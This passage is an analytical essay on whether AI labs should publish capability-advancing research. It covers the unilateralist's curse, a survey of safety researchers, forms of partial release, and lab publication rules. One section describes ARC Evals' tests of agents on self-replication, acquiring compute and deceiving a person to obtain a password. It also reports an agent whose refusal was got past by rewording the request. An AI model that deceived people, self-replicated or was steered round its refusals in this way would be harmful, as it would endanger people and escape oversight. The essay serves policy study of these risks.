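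More recent lags are similar. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and others work out what it did, with the time open models take to catch up halving each generation. These figures cover finished models. A follower also needs chips and data, so its lag may be longer than the time it took to rediscover the method, but copying the leader's outputs can shorten the lag.

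A lab may therefore have a prompting trick to itself for only weeks, and a major training method for several months. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, several months is a large share of the remaining time.

A broader study of science, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), suggests that most discoveries would eventually have been made by someone else. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work, as Church's and Turing's papers both did with Gödel's, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. However, their method counts papers published years apart, so some of the later researchers may have read the earlier papers. They also think that funding and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, which is what matters for timelines.

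### When everyone expects someone else to publish

Suppose ten labs know a method whose publication would do 0.10 points of harm and 0.04 points of good. Each lab thinks there is a 95% chance that another will publish soon, so it holds itself responsible for only 5% of the harm, or 0.005 points. If it discounted the good in the same way, to 0.002 points, it would still not publish. But it is easy to discount the harm and forget to discount the good, which makes publishing look beneficial. If all ten labs make this mistake, the 95% estimate is right only because they all reasoned this way and published, and the world is 0.06 points worse off.

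Private rewards make the mistake more tempting. The first lab to publish gets the credit even if a rival was only a week behind, so a close rival is a reason to hurry. As rivals get closer, the lab's share of the harm shrinks but its reward stays the same.

A similar belief influenced the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose case is described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly guessed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but he vowed to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German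 threat.

"Someone else would do it" is a good argument when the other party's decision doesn't depend on the same reasoning. A competitor whose paper has already been accepted at a conference will publish regardless of what others decide, but one who is also wondering whether to publish might agree to wait.

### The value of waiting

A lab that withholds a result can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, writing about interpretability, pointed out that deleting a post achieves little because readers have copies and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information.

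Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60% chance that publication would do 0.10 points of net good and a 40% chance that it would do 0.10 points of net harm. Publishing now is worth 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.02 points. If three months of study would show for certain which case is true, the lab could publish only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 0.06 points. If the study were right 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.04 points, and at 60% it would be worth 0.02, the same as publishing now. So the lab gains by waiting only if it uses the time to learn something.

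Delay can also destroy the benefit. In the example with a perfect study, waiting stops being worthwhile if the good case loses more than two thirds of its value in those three months. A warning about a model is most useful before the company deploys it, and evidence for a bill before the vote. OpenAI published its loss record partly to support common limits. If the company had waited five months, its models might already have passed a loss of 0.70, making it too late to agree on a limit at that level.

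The harm from publishing also fades faster for some results than for others. A model's test score is outdated once a better model comes out, but developers can use a training method for years. The option to wait is therefore usually worth more for methods than for measurements.

### Why a harmless record proves little

The effects of research are heavy-tailed, with a few results accounting for most of the total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which changes had reduced the computation needed to train language models. Most of the changes they tested at small scale reduced it by less than a factor of two. The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and training data a factor of 3.7, which together made up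 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. These figures rely on extrapolating from small experiments.

Suppose that of every 200 papers, 199 shorten timelines by half a day and one shortens them by 200 days. The average is then about 1.5 days. A lab that publishes 50 such papers has a 78% chance that none of them is the 200-day kind. If so, the lab would estimate the average from its own record as half a day, a third of the true figure. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the same warning about someone whose first five minor publications have gone well.

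Reviewers may not recognise a result that would greatly shorten timelines. The transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a saving of 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, so anyone who had tested the design only on small models would have badly underestimated it. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found practically no correlation between reviewers' scores for papers submitted to a leading AI conference and a measure of how much each paper later redirected research. Conference reviewers judge quality, and people asked specifically about acceleration might do better, but the finding is discouraging.

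Benefits can be heavy-tailed too, so a lab should review an unusually important result carefully rather than automatically keep it secret. A lab with limited time for review should spend most of it on the few results that could plausibly matter a lot.

### The unilateralist's curse

We have so far assumed that one lab decides whether to publish. Often several people could each publish the same result, and then it comes out if any one of them thinks it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse.

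In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is V. Each estimate is V plus a random error, and each person acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose a publication would do 0.05 points of net harm, and researchers estimate its effect with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 points. A single researcher would wrongly publish with a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 29% with two researchers, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

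Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic person decides. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the same thing happens in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much. However, the model assumes that the errors are independent, and ten researchers who all rely on the same mistaken forecast are closer to one independent researcher than to ten.

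In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

### Remedies, and the opposite problem

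The simplest remedy is for everyone who could publish to compare evidence first. But when the dispute is about releasing information, the discussion may spread what some of them want to withhold. People can also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

Another remedy doesn't require the researchers to consult one another. Each considers what publication is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and so requires a higher estimate before publishing. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each require an estimate 0.54 standard errors above zero, and four people one standard error. In the example, each of four researchers would then publish only if they estimated a net good of at least 0.05 points. This lowers the chance of a wrong publication from about 50% to 9%. If publication would actually do 0.05 points of good, the chance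 that it happens falls only from nearly 100% to 94%.

People can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a group, a law or an appointed person. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and publish only if they expect a majority to support it.

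Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The table applies their model to five researchers, with errors of the same size as before.

| Rule | Chance of publishing if it does 0.05 points of harm | Chance of publishing if it does 0.05 points of good |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can publish | 58% | Over 99.9% |
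| One appointed person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Any one of the five can block | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row of the table describes a company that needs approval from its research, security, legal, policy and communications teams. It will almost never publish something harmful by mistake, but it will also suppress more than half of the moderately useful results. When a result is clearly good, it helps that only one group has to publish it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if a single state solved the alignment problem and shared its methods, other states would probably adopt them.

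A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Counting only people who are able to publish biases the vote toward publication, because those who thought a line of research was dangerous may have stayed out of it. Counting everyone the research affects would be fairer but is rarely practical.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the curse to stop people from acting. Many people who defied their colleagues now look right, which gives the objection some support. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also accept that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse can bring a group closer to the right amount of action. AI companies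 now seem to be in that position, because they have commercial reasons for secrecy and disclose less than they used to. Academic researchers have more reason to worry about the curse, because they build careers on being first.

### Cotra's survey

Christiano thought small groups shouldn't act alone against a consensus about risk. He went ahead with his argument for sharing because he believed most AI safety researchers agreed with him, and said that majority opposition in a relevant community would make him more sceptical. A few weeks later, Ajeya Cotra held something close to a vote on the question.

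Cotra was preparing Open Philanthropy's funding programmes for measuring and forecasting what language models could do in the real world. She expected the research to shorten timelines but to do more good than harm, by persuading people that timelines were short, if they were, and by making it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities. To find out whether informed people would want to stop her, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied.

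| Overall view of the programmes | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Many of them found the question difficult. Only 16 had a positive first instinct, and 11 felt torn. Oliver Habryka, who had argued that ChatGPT did a lot to shorten timelines, leaned positive but said it depended on what the money paid for. A $5 million training run on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought projects under about $1 million were probably good. Soares, who saw no plan for reacting to bad news, had no idea.

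Even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, a majority (25 of the 47) would still have been in favour. The choice of the 47 is a more serious problem. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy experts and sceptics, but a different organiser might have chosen different people. The respondents also knew one another's arguments, so their errors were probably far from independent.

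One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, told them she wanted to launch the programme, and didn't make the replies anonymous, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to be polite. One respondent, Christiano, was married to Cotra. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals, part of the organisation he ran, from applying.

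The survey also counted opinions without weighting them by how much good or harm each person expected. If 25 people expect 0.01 points of good and one expects 1 point of harm, the average forecast is negative although nearly everyone is in favour. When effects are heavy-tailed, that one person's reasons may matter more than the number of people in favour. Still, Cotra asked before acting and published the result, which is more than most funders or labs have done.

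### The grants that followed

Support for a programme doesn't settle whether each project in it is a good idea. In July 2024, the forum user defun complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were building better agents. One gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. The other gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig to build a benchmark of web-based office work. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenDevin.

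The grant descriptions don't support one commenter's stronger claim that Open Philanthropy was directly funding OpenDevin, since both grants were for benchmarks. But benchmark work overlaps with agent development. Every benchmark had to come with results from at least one working agent, so Open Philanthropy let grantees improve agent designs along the way. Its staff had said publicly before the grants that they expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

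Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to defun, defended funding people who do a mixture of helpful and harmful work, as long as the funder can check that it gets the helpful part. He also argued that one more benchmark would speed developers up only a little, because they already had others to aim at, while the public had few good ways to see what agents could do. That puts the grants in the third row of this section's first table, with a small k_A and a large k_B. He expected the concern about acceleration to grow as AI came closer to having major effects, and he was mildly sceptical that the benchmarks would be good enough to justify the money.

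*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the kind of benchmark the programme had asked for. It simulates a small software company in which agents have to browse the web, write code and talk to co-workers. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own, mostly the simpler ones. Readers outside the field could see from this how far agents still were from replacing office staff. Xu and colleagues also released the code, so developers could run the same tasks and find where their agents failed.

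## Publication rules in use and ways to release part of a result

TheAgentCompany could have reported its scores without releasing the simulated company. Outsiders would still have learned how well the agents did, and developers would have had one fewer set of tasks to practise on. But nobody could have checked the scores or run the same test on later agents.

Anyone who argues for full publication has to show that releasing only part of the result wouldn't be better, which was the fourth premise of the argument. That premise is probably false for many results, because most results have parts that do different amounts of good and harm.

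### What each form of release keeps

| Form of release | What it keeps | What it gives up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings without methods | The public warning | Other people's ability to check the result | Rivals work out the method from the finding |
| Delay | The whole result, eventually | Timeliness | The benefit expires, or a less careful competitor goes first |
| A trusted circle | Expert criticism | Public understanding and help from newcomers | Somebody leaks it |
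| Disclosure to governments or outside evaluators | An independent check and better-informed decisions | The public's view of the evidence | The recipients don't act on it |
| Redaction | Most of the reasoning | Details that readers need to judge it | The authors remove the wrong part |

Delay works when the harm fades faster than the benefit. Suppose the benefit B shrinks at a rate δ per month as the news gets older, and the acceleration cost A shrinks at a rate λ as other labs find the result for themselves. Publishing after d months then has a net effect of

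B × e^(−δd) − A × e^(−λd)

and a short delay is better than immediate publication if λ/δ is greater than B/A. In the earlier worked example B was 0.10 percentage points and A was 0.05, so the harm would have to fade more than twice as fast as the benefit. If the harm halves every two months and the benefit every twelve, the best delay is a little under four months, and it raises the net effect from 0.05 points to about 0.067. If both halve every six months, any delay makes things worse.

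Partnership on AI distinguishes several kinds of delay. A lab can announce a release date in advance, which gives others time to prepare and makes it awkward for the lab to change its mind. It can also wait for an event, such as another group getting close to publishing the same result.

Sharing a result only within a trusted circle works well when a few people can produce most of the benefit. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous findings, describes scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. A warning about AI capabilities, however, may depend on thousands of people taking it seriously.

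Larger circles are also more likely to leak. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the result, the chance of a leak is 18% for a circle of 20 and 87% for a circle of 200. One critic of publishing interpretability research wanted it shared only within a local cluster of colleagues. When asked how this would work across organisations, the critic could suggest nothing better than keeping the work inside a single research group.

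Redaction can give people time to prepare even if it is only temporary. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists to remove key methods from a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such work for about a year while officials wrote new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the paper. The board could point to a particular recipe, but AI researchers may find it harder to tell which detail matters. Partnership on AI gives the example of an organisation that misjudges which parts are safe to publish, so that a student can reconstruct the rest.

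An outside evaluator can look at evidence that a company won't publish, as METR did at Anthropic. This keeps the evidence away from competitors, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator's judgement.

### Four audiences

Hobbhahn and Chan describe four levels of publication for interpretability research. A researcher can send a private document to a few people, post on a specialist forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, put a paper on arXiv (the site where most AI researchers share their papers), or submit it to a conference. Each level takes more work than the one before and generally reaches more people, a smaller share of whom care mainly about safety.

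Their advice depends on the type of finding:

- A basic insight into how neural networks work is the riskiest, because it could change how developers design or train them. Researchers should start with a few trusted people.
- A technique for detecting something inside a network, such as a probe that reads a concept from its internal activity, usually carries less risk.
- Further evidence for something the field already knows, such as another example of a familiar mechanism, carries very little, and researchers can publish it widely.

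They also ask what the researcher hopes to gain from a larger audience. Most of the direct safety benefit comes from a small community working on similar problems, which the private document and the forum already reach. The conference mainly adds newcomers, academic standing and citations. People on their first unsupervised project have little reason to worry, since they are very unlikely to discover anything dangerous.

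The steps overlap because a result can spread beyond its first audience. Neel Nanda's work on "grokking", where a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. A researcher who posts a result on a forum because few people read it may misjudge who will see it.

The ladder may work almost in reverse for measurements of what AI can do. If Christiano was right that specialists learn little from these measurements, sharing them only in a private document among specialists loses most of the benefit, which a widely read summary without technical details would keep.

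### What ARC Evals left out in 2023

ARC Evals' report of August 2023 is a useful test of redaction because somebody quickly tried to reproduce it. The team wanted to know how close agents it had built from GPT-4 and Claude were to earning money, acquiring computing power and copying themselves. It gave them twelve tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to tricking a student into revealing a password, and they managed only the easiest.

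According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, the team removed complete transcripts of runs and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. A transcript shows every step an agent took and where it got stuck, so a developer could copy what worked and fix what didn't. Researchers working on safety tests could ask for more access. The team also planned to share some of the material with policymakers and AI labs, though the labs were presumably the readers best able to use it to speed up AI.

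The developer of AutoGPT told ARC Evals that a short description of its earlier tests, in the document OpenAI published about GPT-4's safety, had inspired him. Removing transcripts can stop people from copying details, but they can still get the idea from a description. ARC Evals thought something like AutoGPT would soon have appeared anyway, since developers had independently built LangChain, a similar tool, before ARC Evals published anything.

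*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* shows that leaving out details did little to protect the agents' design. Its author, apparently writing within weeks of the report, built a similar agent from GPT-4 and ran it on a laptop. The agent completed five tasks, including every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed. It did worse on one of the harder tasks, setting up a language model on a rented server, and the author didn't attempt three others. This was one person's informal test, so it can't show how much the transcripts would have helped a large company.

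It does show what the original report left out. The author's agent refused to look for a user's password until the author reworded the request. It also objected on ethical grounds to finding the email addresses of a company's new employees. Asked to count the dogs in a picture, it misread the output of an image-recognition service and reported one dog instead of three. A table of scores can record all of these as failures, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. A legislator who doesn't know the reasons for these failures could easily underestimate the agent.

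ARC Evals' best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. It held back because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public discussion, so in effect a minority could block publication.

The redaction was at least reversible. ARC Evals had said it might release more later, and after becoming METR it published a suite of tasks, guidance on getting the best performance out of a model, and research on how much a model can improve with further training and better tools. METR intended the research to help developers decide how large a safety margin to leave. By then, agents like those in the 2023 report were common, so publishing the material revealed much less than it would have earlier. The redaction probably kept little secret, and for some months it left outsiders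 with a poorer explanation of what the agents could do.

### The rules organisations have stated

OpenAI treated openness as a means to an end almost from the start. In January 2016, Greg Brockman wrote that the company considered only its mission immutable and everything else a tactic. He thought the best tactic at the time was to be quite open. When OpenAI released its Charter in 2018, it was still publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

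The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but newer principles may matter more in practice. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles and mentions neither the Charter nor the publication of research. Desmarais (2026) concluded in Euronews that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI and more on getting its technology to many people. Altman also calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry". He promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, so the company could easily say whether the Charter's publication clause still applies.

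Anthropic took a firmer position in 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety* described the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and said it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research. Wasil and colleagues report that Anthropic also said it rarely published capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up AI. One reader asked where the company drew the line between safety and capabilities work, since it counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research. A rule that sorts papers by their purpose will let through a safety method that also greatly advances capabilities.

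Google DeepMind's rule is harder to examine. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal review and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. The company said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

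Partnership on AI published six recommendations in 2021, two for each of three groups. Researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its possible consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider how well a paper deals with its consequences, and set up a separate process for reviewing risk. Following these recommendations improves the decision about whether to publish but doesn't determine it, so two labs could follow all six and still disagree about the same paper.

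| Organisation | Stated or reported rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publish less as safety and security concerns grow, but share safety research | The Charter was still online in June, but the April principles don't mention publishing |
| Anthropic | Rarely publish capabilities work | Seems to hold for methods, though the company published its loss curve in December |
| Google DeepMind | Delay strategic papers by six months | Hard for outsiders to check, since the rule became public through staff interviews |
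| Partnership on AI | Six recommendations on disclosure and review | Voluntary, so they apply only where somebody adopts them |

None of the companies' rules defines how much acceleration is too much. OpenAI's clause is a forecast, so the company can't violate it. Anthropic's "rarely" allows exceptions, and the 2026 loss disclosures suggest that both companies now decide case by case. A more useful rule would specify which kinds of result it covers, who decides, and what would lead the company to release a withheld result.

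### Secrecy by default

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the default at most labs, which publish a result unless they have a reason to withhold it.

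The institute was trying to clear up its confusion about basic questions, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal or reason about itself. Soares thought clear answers might also show people how to build more powerful AI, and that nobody could reliably predict which answers would. Researchers who knew this had begun to avoid ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked through. At closed retreats they found they could think more freely. Secrecy by default let them follow an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. It also let them spend time on research instead of explaining it to outsiders.

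This argument is better than one based on a general fear of acceleration because it explains why reviewing finished papers isn't enough. By the time a review board sees a paper, the researchers may already have dropped the most important line of thought. The argument applies best to a small group looking for basic insights. A team measuring what agents can do has less reason to fear its own ideas, and its results do little good if nobody hears about them.

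The secrecy had serious drawbacks. Outsiders couldn't point out mistakes in work they hadn't seen, and potential recruits and donors had little recent research to judge the institute by. In December 2020 the institute reported that the research programme had largely failed, in the sense that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main focus. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails. But other researchers could learn little from the attempt, and some may repeat it.

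Withholding a result also does not stop others from discovering it. In November 2025 the institute's governance team proposed to address this with an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. The agreement would cap the computation used to train a model and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

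The cap needs the research ban because better algorithms do more with the same computation. Suppose the cap is 10^24 operations and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years, a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the agreement began. The countries would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would cover computers too small and too common to monitor.

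People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone can also use the ban to answer the claim that somebody else will publish anyway. If the ban works, nobody else is looking for the result, so withholding it does much more good. They would accept slower science for the same reason people accept limits on bioweapons research.

A ban on research would still be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, whereas an algorithm is only text. Wasil and colleagues point out that once someone illegally posts a sensitive file, many people can download it before the authorities remove it. Researchers also couldn't easily challenge a bad decision, because an official who forbids a paper may not be able to explain why without describing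 the dangerous idea. Some safety research would probably become illegal, or at least too risky for a young researcher to choose. The governance team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Telling safety from profit and credit

A company that keeps a training method secret slows its competitors, whether it wants to prevent a catastrophe or to sell more subscriptions. The motive matters because it suggests what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

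Companies often cite both safety and competition when they withhold details. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Anthropic said it redacted material from METR's report because the material could accelerate other developers, which also fits either motive. Partnership on AI warned that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and call it responsible publication.

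The best evidence of why a company withholds results comes from choices where safety and commercial motives conflict. A company worried mainly about safety should be willing to show withheld evidence to outsiders who don't compete with it, publish safety results that make its own models look bad, and say what would end the secrecy. According to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind had become reluctant to publish papers that compared its Gemini models unfavorably with rivals. If so, the reluctance looks commercial, since an unflattering comparison gives competitors little technical help. It's hard to find a commercial reason for ARC Evals' secrecy, because it had no model to sell, offered access to other safety researchers, and withheld material even though it thought release would probably do good.

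Wasil and colleagues want each lab to have a board that reviews publication decisions, with at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. They expect just three to ten decisions at a lab to need a full review, and OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022. But they admit that board members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper the company's leaders were keen to publish. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought people who work on risky results should have no stake in the profits.

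Publishing also earns researchers credit. Offering them that credit without publication is one way to separate a safety reason for publishing from a wish for recognition. In the 1670s Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv, and later revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". The anagram let him keep the law secret and later prove he had found it first. A modern researcher can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the paper that nobody can realistically turn back into the text. When the paper comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

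Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers store a risky paper in a private, time-stamped archive and release it when another team publishes a sufficiently similar finding, or after a set period. Somebody would have to decide what counts as similar, and the two papers would probably split the citations. The system would also delay useful safety information unless researchers could appeal. Still, researchers who only want to establish priority would lose fairly little by using it. Researchers who insist on immediate publication should be able to say who needs the result now and what those people would do with it.

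A company may publish a method partly to escape export controls, which generally exempt basic research and information in the public domain.

### One agent design, released six ways

Suppose a small safety lab finds that agents complete 60% of long tasks instead of 40% if they write a plain-English log after each step and reread it before the next. Other developers are trying to get the same improvement from a hidden memory, which passes information between steps in a form that nobody can read. Publishing the result would help developers build more capable agents, but it may also persuade some of them to keep their agents' memory readable.

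The table uses invented figures in percentage points of catastrophic risk. As before, each month lost does 0.10 points of harm.

| Form of release | Benefit from understanding | Benefit from a safer design | Months lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, scores and code to everyone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.8 | +0.02 |
| Scores only | 0.03 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Everything, four months later | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 | +0.02 |
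| Everything, to twenty trusted researchers | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.005 |
| Everything, to governments and an outside evaluator | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.025 |
| Redacted paper with the design but no scores or code | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 | +0.03 |

Publishing only the scores is the worst choice here, though it looks cautious. Rivals learn that better memory makes agents much more capable but get no particular reason to make that memory readable. Delay has a similar problem, since many of them will have built a hidden memory after four months. Hobbhahn and Chan's ladder would share the result first with the trusted researchers, who can check it but have little influence over what large companies build.

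Publishing the design without the scores or the code works better than publishing everything, because developers get the readable method but no striking number to show investors. The lab can also give the scores to governments and an evaluator. If doing both keeps 0.03 points of benefit from understanding and 0.05 from the safer design, and shortens timelines by 0.35 months, the net effect is +0.045 points, more than twice that of full publication.

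All of this assumes that developers haven't yet chosen a design. If the leading companies have already committed to hidden memory, the benefit from a safer design disappears. Full publication then does 0.04 points of net harm, publishing the design alone does 0.02, and telling governments and the evaluator is the best choice left. So the lab should first try to find out what the leading companies are building. An evaluator who works inside those companies may know, but may have signed an agreement not to tell.
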